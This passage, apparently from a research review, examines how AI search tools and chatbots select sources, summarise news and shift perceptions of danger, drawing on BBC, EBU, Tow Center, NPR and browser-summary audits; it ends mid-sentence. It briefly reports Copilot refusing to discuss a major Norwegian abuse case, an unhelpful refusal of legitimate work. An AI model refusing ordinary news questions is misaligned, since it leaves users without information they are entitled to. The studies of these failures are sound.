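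Leaving out local outlets could do more harm. Although 44% of the Zurich questions were explicitly about Switzerland, Swiss sources made up only 22.2% of ChatGPT's citations and 33.1% of Perplexity's. When asked which canton the mountain village of Blatten is in, Perplexity cited the English Wikipedia, Le Monde and the World Socialist Web Site more often than SRF, the Swiss public broadcaster. Foreign outlets are likely to cover a Swiss disaster but not Swiss road deaths, so an answer that relies on them may overstate the rarer danger.

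Ownership may influence selection too. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that Baidu's AI search service, Wenxin, took 20.0% of its citations from Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu owns. No other service in the study cited Baijiahao. Wenxin drew 70.8% of its citations from 20 websites, compared with 20.5% for DeepSeek. If a platform like Baijiahao ranked alarming posts highly, an AI service that relied on it could pass on the effects of that ranking to people who never open the platform's feed.

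Chatbot users often can't tell whose reporting they are reading. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, March 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on Canadian journalism. Without web search, the models showed at least some knowledge of 74% of the stories from before their training ended, and 92% of those answers named no source. Some of these omissions may have been unavoidable, because a model may have no record of where it learned something.

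When the researchers asked about 140 articles with web search switched on, the answers linked to a Canadian news site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. When asked for sources, the models named them in 74% to 97% of answers, so leaving them out is a default that companies could change. Naming the source matters for risk perception because a sentence such as "residents say the area is unsafe" means something different if it comes from a tabloid's interview with two people rather than a police survey.

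### Which dangers get an AI answer

A search company can also decide whether a danger gets an AI answer at all. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 Google searches in 2024 and 2025. The share of Covid searches that produced an AI Overview rose from 1% to 66%, an increase that can't be explained by a change in what people typed. The researchers link it to President Trump's January 2025 order ending federal efforts against online misinformation. That may have been Google's reason, but two sets of searches a year apart can't establish it.

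Searches about some dangers are still much less likely than others to get a summary. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports the results of 55,393 trending US searches run in spring 2026. AI Overviews appeared for 26.6% of health searches but only 7.4% of climate searches. The health figure is well below Newzdash's 61%, perhaps because trending searches are often names or other short phrases, which rarely trigger summaries.

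Phrasing mattered even more than topic. Questions produced a summary 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. Questions beginning with "is", such as "is the station safe", produced one 55.5% of the time. In the Australian audit by the ADM+S Centre, searches about political issues got longer explanations, while those about political news often got less detailed ones. If the same is true of crime, people will get less background just after an attack than at other times, even though they may need it more then.

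Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews use better sources than ordinary search results. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer highly credible sources and fewer obscure websites than ordinary results did. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average, scoring 0.732 out of 1 compared with 0.611 for the ordinary first page. They also found that 29.8% of the cited sites didn't appear on that page. The two teams used different searches, dates and credibility ratings, and many sites in the later study had no rating.

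Even credible sources don't necessarily give a balanced picture of danger. The New York Times scores 0.859 on the credibility scale that Xu and colleagues used, despite its heavy coverage of homicide. Each report of a murder can be accurate even though murders get far more coverage than their share of deaths would justify.

### Crime where local news has disappeared

Some places have little local reporting for AI tools to use. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes research by Marianne Aubin Le Quéré on "news deserts", areas that have lost most or all of their local news. When she searched for information such as a county's crime statistics, the AI Overviews for these areas were shorter and less specific, and relied heavily on large databases and aggregators. She presented this research at a panel discussion, and the article doesn't give figures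 for the size of the difference.

An AI answer with less local news to draw on isn't always more frightening. If the town with the station stabbing had no newspaper, an AI Overview might give the county's crime rate and not mention Friday's attack. That could leave residents with a more accurate idea of their risk than five articles about the victim would. But crime rates can vary widely between towns in the same county, and there would be no reporter to point out that this was the third attack in ten years, or that the police had already arrested a suspect.

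### The missing audit of dangers

No published audit seems to compare the share of AI news digests given to each danger with the deaths or other harm it causes. The election studies measure political issues and parties, and the source studies count websites. Studies of summaries, such as *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), use articles chosen by the researchers, so they can't show which dangers a chatbot would select.

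To fill this gap, researchers would need to ask chatbots open questions, such as "What's in the news today?" or "What are the biggest dangers in my town?", because a question about murder will produce an answer about murder. They would then have to measure each danger's share of all the articles published that day, of the pages the chatbot retrieved and of its final answer. Suppose homicide accounts for 1% of deaths, 40% of published articles about death, 50% of retrieved pages and 30% of the space in the answer. The search would have raised homicide's representation ratio from 40 to 50, and the writing would have lowered it to 30. An audit of the answer alone could not separate these two effects.

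The audit would also need more than one measure of harm, such as deaths and lost years of life, and several years of data for terrorism. It should include both plain and personal questions, weighted by how often real users ask them. Otherwise it might miss the fragmentation that Geiß found, or overstate how common it is.

Such an audit would need far more answers than the 205 that Damião and colleagues collected. If homicide's true share of stories is 20%, a random sample of 205 stories has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the audit could easily miss a rise from 20% to 24%. With 2,000 stories, the margin falls to about 1.8 points. Stories from the same day often concern the same event, so the researchers would have to collect them over weeks or months to prevent a single notorious murder from determining the result.

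## Audits of whether AI news answers are accurate

Broadcasters and journalism researchers have repeatedly tested whether AI news answers are accurate, but not which dangers the answers emphasise. Publishers had a strong reason to start with accuracy, because AI products were putting publishers' names on mistakes. Accuracy is also easier to test, since a checker can compare an answer with the facts without deciding how much attention a danger deserves.

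### Apple's false alerts

In December 2024, a new Apple feature on some iPhones condensed several notifications into a line or two. Willison (2024) recorded two early mistakes. The feature turned a BBC headline into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", about the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. It also turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

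The second mistake shows how a small cut can change the event being reported, since many people wanted under a warrant are never caught. If the software had shortened "Police seek arrest over station stabbing" in the same way, residents would have believed the danger was over.

The Mangione alert carried the BBC's logo, according to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*. The BBC complained, and on 16 January 2025 Apple announced it was suspending the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reports that Apple put a warning about possible errors on the summaries it kept. Nobody had counted the correct alerts, so these cases don't show how often the feature was wrong.

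### The first tests of chatbots

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and collected 362 answers to measure their error rate. According to Nieman Lab, the BBC gave all four chatbots access to its website, asked them to use its articles where possible and had journalists who knew each topic review the answers.

The journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that 19% of answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors and 13% of quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or invented. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy but perhaps not this much. According to Press Gazette, Deborah Turness, head of BBC News, suggested that the assistants did not separate fact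 from opinion or current reports from old ones.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) describes a narrower test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Researchers pasted excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, into eight AI search tools and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 answers. The paid version of Perplexity gave more right answers and more wrong answers than the free version because it declined to answer less often.

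The test shows that these tools were a poor way to trace an alarming claim to its source. Of a possible 200 links from Grok 3, 154 led to error pages. The 60% error rate can't be generalized to all news questions, because few people paste in an excerpt and ask where it came from. The researchers used only excerpts that Google could find within its first three results, so Google could not have failed the test. Some of the publishers had also blocked the AI tools.

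### The study by 22 broadcasters

The BBC then repeated its study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the results from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages.

The organisers started with questions people had typed into search engines and chose 30 that as many of the broadcasters as possible had covered. They did not consider how hard the questions were. Examples include "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to free versions of the same four assistants, starting a new chat each time. Every question began with a request to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally blocked AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks.

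271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 answers to questions that some broadcasters had added. They didn't know which assistant had produced each answer. They rated its accuracy, its sources, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting, and whether it gave enough context for a non-expert. On each point, they marked the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A factual error was significant if it could materially mislead a reader, judged by what was known on the day of the answer.

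Of the answers to the 30 shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The table shows the share with significant issues. The figures for factual errors come from the study's raw counts and leave out misquotations.

| Significant issue | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Sources | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
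| Factual errors | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| Context | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 14% |

With misquotations included, 20% of all answers had significant accuracy problems, and each assistant's figure was between 18% and 22%.

Gemini looks far worse than the others because of sourcing problems, but it made the fewest significant factual errors. In 42% of cases it gave no link to a specific page, which the study automatically counted as a significant issue. Without Gemini, the share of answers with significant sourcing problems falls from 31% to 18%. The other rows don't support reading the top row as evidence that Gemini was twice as likely as Copilot to mislead people about a danger.

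Questions about dangers were among those the assistants handled worst. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the earthquake's death toll, 46% about the bombing of Yemen and 38% about whether climate change was getting better, compared with 9% about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. With only about 90 answers per question, the differences among the three dangers could be chance, but the gap between them and the World Cup question is too large to be chance.

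The EBU says the assistants struggled with changing facts, complicated timelines and disputed claims, all of which are common in reports of attacks and disasters. The study's questions may even have been too easy in this respect, because the organisers had to settle them well in advance, and few of the stories were still developing when the assistants answered. A question about the station stabbing on Friday night would have been harder.

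### How the errors changed particular dangers

Copilot's answer about bird flu was one of three that could mislead people about the danger, each in a different way. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked whether to worry, Copilot replied that outbreaks in mammals had doubled in a year and called this worrying. It didn't mention how people catch the virus or whether they can pass it on. RTBF's journalist considered the answer anxiety-provoking. The doubling may have been correct, but readers couldn't tell from it how large their own risk was.

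When the BBC asked Copilot a similar question, it answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, using a BBC article from 2006 as its source. Gemini described the risk to human health as very low and attributed this to an expert consensus from "BBC News and other health authorities". The BBC is not a health authority, so the answer gave readers a bad reason to feel reassured, whether or not the risk was low.

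A ChatGPT answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT made extreme weather look less connected to climate change than the evidence suggested. According to the answer, climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. Scientists had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. The 29 may not have been typical, so the 86% might not apply to the other 190, but the lack of information about those 190 was not evidence that climate change had played no part in them.

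Answers about the Myanmar earthquake erred in the other direction. The US Geological Survey's forecast model gave a 35% chance that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini's answer to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE included the possibility of more than 10,000 deaths but left out the probability. Perplexity's answer to Italy's Rai gave the forecast's range and described it as lacking official confirmation. The range was a forecast produced just after the earthquake, but that description made it sound like an early count of the dead.

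Presenting opinions as facts or misquoting sources can also change how threatening a conflict seems. In an answer to Czech Radio, Copilot presented as fact a politician's view, taken from an interview, that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Gemini gave the German broadcaster ZDF a quotation describing Hungary's Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", but the quotation did not appear in the cited source. In a story about a strike, Perplexity softened a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

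One error concerned Peter Sullivan, a British man who spent more than 38 years in prison for murder before a court quashed his conviction. According to ChatGPT, the police reopened their investigation after his exoneration, but the BBC article it cited showed that they had reopened it while the appeal was still under way. A reader could wrongly conclude that the police had waited for the court's decision before looking for the real killer.

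These examples include both exaggerated and minimised dangers. The EBU chose them to illustrate types of error and did not count how many erred in each direction, so the 20% figure for accuracy can't show whether AI answers make people more or less afraid overall. The examples also include errors of both selection and transformation. Copilot selected a 2006 article about bird flu, while ChatGPT found a sound source on extreme weather and rewrote it badly. A tool that only shortens an article the user has opened can't select the wrong source, which may help explain why a 2026 audit found AI browsers broadly accurate at summarising news.

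The assistants also rarely gave "nobody knows yet" as an answer, although it is often the best one in the hours after a disaster. They refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first study. Some refusals were unhelpful. Copilot, for example, would not discuss a major Norwegian case in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients. But a confidently worded wrong answer is harder to notice than a refusal, and journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, far longer than most users would spend.

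### How much the 45% means

The headline of the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) claims that this happens 45% of the time. That overstates the result, because the 45% includes answers with no link to a source, even if everything in them was true. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies or misquotations.

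The broadcasters were also judging products that compete with them for readers and use their work. Some had a further interest in the outcome. CBC/Radio-Canada, for example, was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the EBU has used the results to call for regulation. Hiding the assistants' names kept journalists from favouring one company, but they still knew the answers came from AI.

The EBU gave the journalists shared definitions and examples, and project teams checked every issue marked as significant. These steps should have removed many unfair criticisms but probably did less to find errors that a journalist had missed, so the checking may have lowered the total number of issues recorded.

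But the share of answers with any significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and the share with significant accuracy problems from 8% to 40%. Assistants may work better in some languages than in others, or some journalists may have rated answers more strictly. The EBU acknowledges both possibilities and warns against ranking countries. To separate the two explanations, it could have had journalists from several broadcasters rate the same answers and reported how often they agreed.

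Some of the criteria matter more to a broadcaster than to a reader worried about a risk. An answer Copilot gave ZDF credited the broadcaster with an analysis by a researcher at Imperial College London, which found that climate change had increased the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. The mistake could make ZDF look partisan, but correct attribution would have left a reader's idea of the fire risk much the same.

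Asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reporting may also have caused some of the sourcing problems. Gemini often used phrases such as "according to Radio France" without linking to Radio France, perhaps because the question had mentioned it. Evaluators found incorrect or unverifiable attributions of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Most people don't name a broadcaster when they ask about an earthquake, so the sourcing figures may not carry over to ordinary use. However, lifting the blocks gave the assistants better access to good journalism than they normally have.

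The study's biggest gap is the lack of a human baseline. The same journalists didn't rate newspaper articles or search results by the same rules, and reporters covering an earthquake also get details wrong. The EBU replies that news organisations have procedures for acknowledging and correcting their errors. That is a good reason to hold AI companies to account, but it doesn't show that AI products are less accurate than the articles people would otherwise have read.

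### Newer models

The EBU study tested versions that were already being replaced. By the time it appeared, OpenAI had moved free users from GPT-4o to a basic version of GPT-5, although free Gemini users still had the model that the journalists tested. These are the versions behind the main audits:

| Audit | Date of test | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | December 2024 | ChatGPT Enterprise (GPT-4o), Copilot Pro, standard Gemini, Perplexity Pro |
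| Tow Center | February 2025 | ChatGPT Search, Copilot, DeepSeek Search, Gemini, Grok 2, Grok 3 (beta), Perplexity, Perplexity Pro |
| EBU and BBC | May and June 2025 | Free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity |

The assistants improved between the two BBC rounds. BBC journalists found a significant issue in 51% of the answers they rated in the first round and 37% in the second, a drop too large to be chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, since the second round had only 237 answers. The rounds also weren't fully comparable. The BBC used some paid versions in the first round and only free ones in the second, which should have made improvement harder, but the second round also had fewer developing stories, which should have made it easier.

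The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared since. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cites the 45% figure in its report on a United Nations event in July 2026, where the EBU pressed for accountability from AI companies. The answers behind that figure were more than a year old by then, so it is a useful record of the assistants of mid-2025 but a poor estimate of how often today's models are wrong.

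Other tests have used newer models, but they measure how often chatbots repeat false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims that are spreading online. In the January edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated ten such claims more than 28% of the time. In July, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that 11 AI tools repeated ten false claims favouring China 24% of the time in English and 33% of the time in Mandarin. The researchers attribute the gap to the sources available in each language.

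These rates are not comparable with the EBU's 20% figure for accuracy, because NewsGuard picks claims it already knows to be false and widespread, while the EBU used ordinary questions about the news. Each NewsGuard test also uses only ten claims, so a couple of unusually convincing ones could change the result considerably.

### False stories about wars

In August 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, tested six chatbots and four search engines on 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR worked with NewsGuard on the questions. Abu-Fadel (2026) describes the test in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, but does not name the model versions.

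One question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Russia had shelled a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv in June, and Kremlin-aligned accounts had blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots caught the false premise, and Gemini traced the story to a Russian disinformation campaign.

Overall, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results (15%), even though the standard for them was generous. NPR counted a page as a failure only if all of its relevant links offered false information, so a page with one accurate link below several false ones passed. With only 30 questions, the size of the gap between chatbots and search engines is uncertain.

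The AI summaries above the search results debunked most of the stories but failed more often than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions, and most of them failed.

Google objected that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The second point limits what we can conclude from the test, because most people who ask about a war don't start with a piece of propaganda. But those who do have probably just seen the false story in a feed, and a correction would help them most. Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of students did as well using a search engine.

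A chatbot could still pass this test and give bad evidence. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, but the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Abu-Fadel also cites research from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the pages linked in Google's AI Overviews did not support about 11% of the overviews' factual claims.

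Chatbots may do well on foreign propaganda partly because professional fact-checkers have already written about it. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found that models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, which would explain some of the difference. If their articles do help, chatbots will be less reliable on local rumours. A false report of a second attacker at a station could spread through a town in an evening, before any fact-checker had heard of it.

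## Whether AI summaries make news more or less frightening

An AI tool can get every fact right and still make a danger sound worse or milder than the article did, because it keeps only some of the facts and rewords them. Early experiments suggested that language models would keep the frightening parts. In the largest test of real products so far, summaries were calmer than the articles on average, but some added fear when the article had none.

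### An early model that kept the threats

Psychologists use a laboratory version of the telephone game to study how stories change. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and researchers count the details that survive. People in these chains pass on negative details more readily than positive ones, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*.

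Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, ran transmission chains with ChatGPT instead of people. They asked the January 2023 version to shorten a story, then to shorten its own summary, and then to shorten the result once more. They ran five of these chains in each of five experiments, using texts from earlier studies of people so they could compare the results.

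One story follows a girl flying to Australia who gets a free upgrade to business class but sits near a man with a nasty cold. The share of negative details that ChatGPT kept was about 12 percentage points higher than the share of positive ones. The story also has ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted these details negatively. This goes further than leaving out good news, because it can add a crime that wasn't in the original story.

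Another experiment used consumer reports about invented products. The report on a running shoe included a threat (the strap can cause sprained ankles in other sports), an unpleasant detail (the fabric may smell) and a neutral one (the maker analyses how customers run). ChatGPT kept threats about 52 percentage points more often than the other statements. The gap between unpleasant and neutral statements was only 7 points, so the model favoured threats much more than it favoured unpleasant details.

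That may have been sensible, because the instructions presented the statements as help for a friend who wanted to buy the product, and a friend would rather hear about the ankles than the smell. PsyPost's *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias* (2023) quotes one of the researchers making a similar point, that a tool that gives climbers daily advice should stress an approaching storm, but a tool that summarises news shouldn't exaggerate threats.

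Most of the change happened in the first summary, so one summary is enough to produce this bias. Acerbi and Stubbersfield thought it plausible that later models would share it, since those models learn from similar human-written text. But the researchers tested only one early model with one instruction, and used no news reports.

### Framing in one-sentence summaries

In news research, framing means presenting an event through a particular interpretation, for example by stressing one aspect, leaving out another or using judgemental words. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives the example of a BBC story about a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages. The BBC's own summary reported that finding, while a model's summary described a country hit by "a growing scandal". Both summaries fit the facts, but the model's is more alarming.

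Their benchmark, known as FIFO, covers 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 older systems, including GPT-4 and early versions of Claude and LLaMA. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary framed its subject. Experts then checked 320 of the votes. They agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, but they also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had passed as neutral. The researchers used those two figures to correct the totals:

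framing rate = 0.778 × share voted framed + 0.163 × share voted not framed

If the models mark 40% of one system's summaries as framed and 60% of another's, the corrected rates are 41% and 53%, which shrinks the difference from 20 points to 12.

People used framing in 31% of their summaries of health and science stories and about 53% of their summaries of political stories. Nearly all of the more capable models exceeded the human rate for politics, and many exceeded it for health and science. Models with extra training on BBC summaries had framing rates roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without it. Framing therefore seems to depend on how a company trains its model, and is not inevitable when a text is shortened.

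More framing doesn't necessarily mean more fear. "Your breakfast could be killing you" and "Fish lovers can relax" both frame the study of smoked fish and cancer, and FIFO would count them the same. Length may also have contributed to the framing, since longer summaries have more room for interpretation. Framed summaries averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, but the correlation between length and framing was weak, at 0.19. FIFO is good evidence that many models added interpretation where BBC journalists had not, but it can't show whether this made the summaries scarier.

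### Toxic language, a lorry and an explosion

A piece of news may pass through several models before anyone reads it, and small changes at each step could add up. For example, one model might translate a local report, another might shorten it for a news app, and a chatbot might then use the short version to answer a question.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts through six models for 50 steps. Rude and hostile language disappeared quickly. The mix of positive and negative texts stayed much the same when the models only had to rephrase, but changed more when they could continue a text or take inspiration from it.

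The researchers describe these changes with the idea of an attractor, a value that texts drift towards wherever they start. To find it, they fit a straight line to the starting and final values of a property such as positivity:

final value = a + s × starting value

If s is between −1 and 1, the texts eventually settle at a ÷ (1 − s). For example, the made-up values a = 0.2 and s = 0.5 give 0.4. The strength of the attractor is 1 minus the absolute value of s. At a strength of 1, all texts end up at the same value after one chain, and at 0 they keep their differences. One of the six models, Llama3-8B, settled on a less positive tone than most of the others. A news app could therefore become gloomier or more cheerful if its owner switched models, even if the articles stayed the same.

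Repeated AI translation can also add a danger that wasn't in the original story. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a car. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was about a bus and a large rock, and by the fiftieth it included an explosion. This is close to a worst case, because the model was small and Thai caused more errors than any of the other five languages. French caused few, and the researchers reduced the distortion by giving stricter instructions and making the model's choice of words less random.

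### What survives a hundred relays

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, looked more closely at what disappears. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, then passed the result on in the same way 100 times. At the end, they told the model to share the text with a human reader. They ran 100 of these chains for each text across five studies, each about a different property.

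A 195-word article about library renovations contained 26 facts and phrases that the researchers could track. On average, 8.8 of them (34%) survived in a text of about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 relays, after which the text hardly changed. The name of the city always survived, while percentages, quotations and hedges (words that signal doubt) usually didn't. Hedges had a half-life of one relay, so the first summary would often remove them, though this is a rough estimate because the article had only two hedges. The article said that the budget was "likely to increase", and without the hedge a reader might think the increase was certain.

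Ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners ranged from extremely cautious to absolutely sure. On a scale from 0 to 10, their certainty ran from 2.4 to 7.2 at the start, and all of them ended close to 4.4. The gap between the five most cautious texts and the five most confident fell from 3.06 points to 0.25. In Perez and colleagues' terms, s is about 0.08, which indicates a very strong attractor. The relays made cautious claims firmer and overconfident claims weaker. After enough relays, a careful report that smoked fish might raise the risk of cancer and a tabloid's claim that it definitely does could sound equally certain.

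A text on data privacy set out three points of view. On average, the final texts kept fewer than one of them, and only 59% still mentioned that each option had drawbacks. The model tended to replace "some people argue" with a list of principles, so a reader might not realise that anyone disagreed.

One text made four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family houses, and another made four about a controversial speaker at a university. The final texts kept 25% of the key ideas from the more persuasive arguments and 14% of those from the less persuasive ones. The argument about the danger of violence at the speaker's event survived better than those about the university's reputation or the educational value of the talk. Overall, arguments for and against each proposal survived about equally well.

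The last study used social media posts about a change of career. The most emotional post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity. In a separate test, a post that expressed anxiety was still mainly anxious in 96% of the chains after 100 relays. The figure then dropped to 27% after an instruction to share the post with a human reader, and more than half of the anxious posts became hopeful. For anger, the figure fell from 94% to 59% at the same step, while joy barely changed.

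Although the instruction didn't ask for a cheerful tone, Ghafouri and Ferrara think its mention of a human reader may have triggered the model's training to be helpful, which made its output more positive. If so, a summary written for the public could be much calmer than the same information passed between machines. But a post about moving to a new city is easier to present hopefully than a report of a stabbing, and the study didn't test posts about physical danger.

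These results are more compatible with those of Acerbi and Stubbersfield than they seem. The early experiments counted dangerous details, whereas this one measured expressed feeling. A model could easily keep details such as a sprained ankle while reducing the expressed feeling, for example by dropping exclamation marks.

### How people judged the relayed texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people for each study and showed them either the original text or one that had been through the whole process. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Hardly anyone who read the relayed version could say how many jobs the project would create or which councillor had opposed it.

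Readers found the relayed versions of the sweetener texts more credible. Credibility ratings rose from 3.78 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale for the cautious text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the confident one. Readers also found the level of confidence in the relayed versions more appropriate. The original paragraphs were deliberately overcautious or overconfident, so readers may have had good reason to prefer something in between. These results therefore don't show that people generally trust a text more after an AI has removed its evidence. In the other studies, readers noticed what was missing and rated the relayed library article as less informative, the emotional posts as less genuine and the text about the speaker as much less fair to both sides.

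That last text gives the only direct evidence here about a danger. After reading the relayed version, people rated safety as more important, at 4.43 out of 5 compared with 4.00. Their ratings of free speech and educational value did not change, nor did their support for letting the speaker appear. The relays made a risk more salient without frightening language, by keeping the argument about violence and losing more of the other arguments. This was one of eight results for that text, so it needs to be replicated.

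### Three browsers and 13,777 articles

Researchers wrote the instructions used in all of these experiments. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, published by Yan Xia and colleagues in July 2026, instead tested the summary features built into browsers. The researchers collected political articles that 15 American outlets, including MSNBC, Reuters and Fox News, had published between January 2024 and June 2025. In February and March 2026, their software opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and requested the standard summary. All three browsers produced usable summaries for 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

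GPT-5.2 labelled the fear and the anger in each article and summary as absent, moderate or strong, and a separate program labelled each text as negative or not. GPT-5.5 then checked every summary sentence against the article and marked the sentence as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify.

| | Edge | Comet | Chrome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences supported by the article | 88.3% | 83.4% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
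| Sentences contradicted by it | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Sentences it can't verify | 9.9% | 14.3% | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| Negative articles with a neutral summary | 36% | 31% | 37% | 34.8% |
| Angry articles with a less angry summary | 73% | 42% | 53% | 56.1% |
| Fearful articles with a less fearful summary | 27% | 17% | 20% | 21.2% |
| Fearless articles with a fearful summary | 6% | 14% | 15% | 11.7% |

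Edge's summaries were the most accurate of the three and also the calmest, so a company doesn't have to choose between accuracy and calm. When an article contained no anger, its summary did only 2.3% of the time. Fear was harder to remove than anger and easier to add. Anger often comes from a writer's choice of verbs, and a summary can replace "blasted" with "criticised" without losing any information. Fear may come more from the events themselves, such as the station stabbing, which a summary has to mention.

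The summaries were also less vivid. Of the articles that the researchers' software rated as highly engaging, 78% got a less engaging summary. The availability heuristic suggests that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples of it. If so, a flat account of the stabbing should raise their estimate of the risk less than a dramatic one would.

Results varied by topic. Summaries reduced fear in 36% of the fearful articles about religion and added it to 6% of those without it. For crime, the figures were 17% and 18%, and for immigration they were 17% and 22%. This suggests that the calming effect was weakest for some of the subjects where people worry about their safety. But the two percentages refer to different groups of articles and the differences between them could be chance, so they don't show that summaries made crime news more frightening overall. Crime articles were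 among the most likely to lose negative language, so a crime summary could be less harsh about the people involved and still be just as fearful.

### How a summary adds fear

To find out why summaries added fear, Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but had a fearful summary in all three browsers. They concluded that the browsers had seldom invented anything, and that shortening the articles had made a threat or conflict more prominent by condensing it into a brief statement and weakening the hedges around it.

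A 20-paragraph MSNBC article covered a proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend checks" from government savings, with calculations and quotations from both sides. The summaries began by stating that the payments would almost certainly not happen. Summaries of an article in The Hill about a complicated election contest used words such as "flashpoint" and "conflict".

The order of events also mattered. One article began by reporting that a fire was under control and then explained where it had started, but the summaries began with the fire breaking out. Journalists usually put the latest development first, and after an emergency that is often the reassuring part. A chronological summary would report a stabbing before the arrest, so a reader who stopped after one sentence would think the attacker was still free.

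Errors can have the same effect. In a sample of 90 summaries, the researchers found that models often merged different people's statements. One article reported a rights advocate's prediction that about 200 immigration agents would begin raids in Chicago before dawn. The summary attributed these details to both rights advocates and local officials, which made the details sound better confirmed than they were.

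### When the mix of news matters

Summaries that remove fear from 21.2% of fearful articles and add it to 11.7% of fearless ones sound certain to reduce it overall. They aren't, because the result depends on how many articles there are of each kind. If F is the number of fearful articles and N the number of fearless ones, fearful texts become more common when

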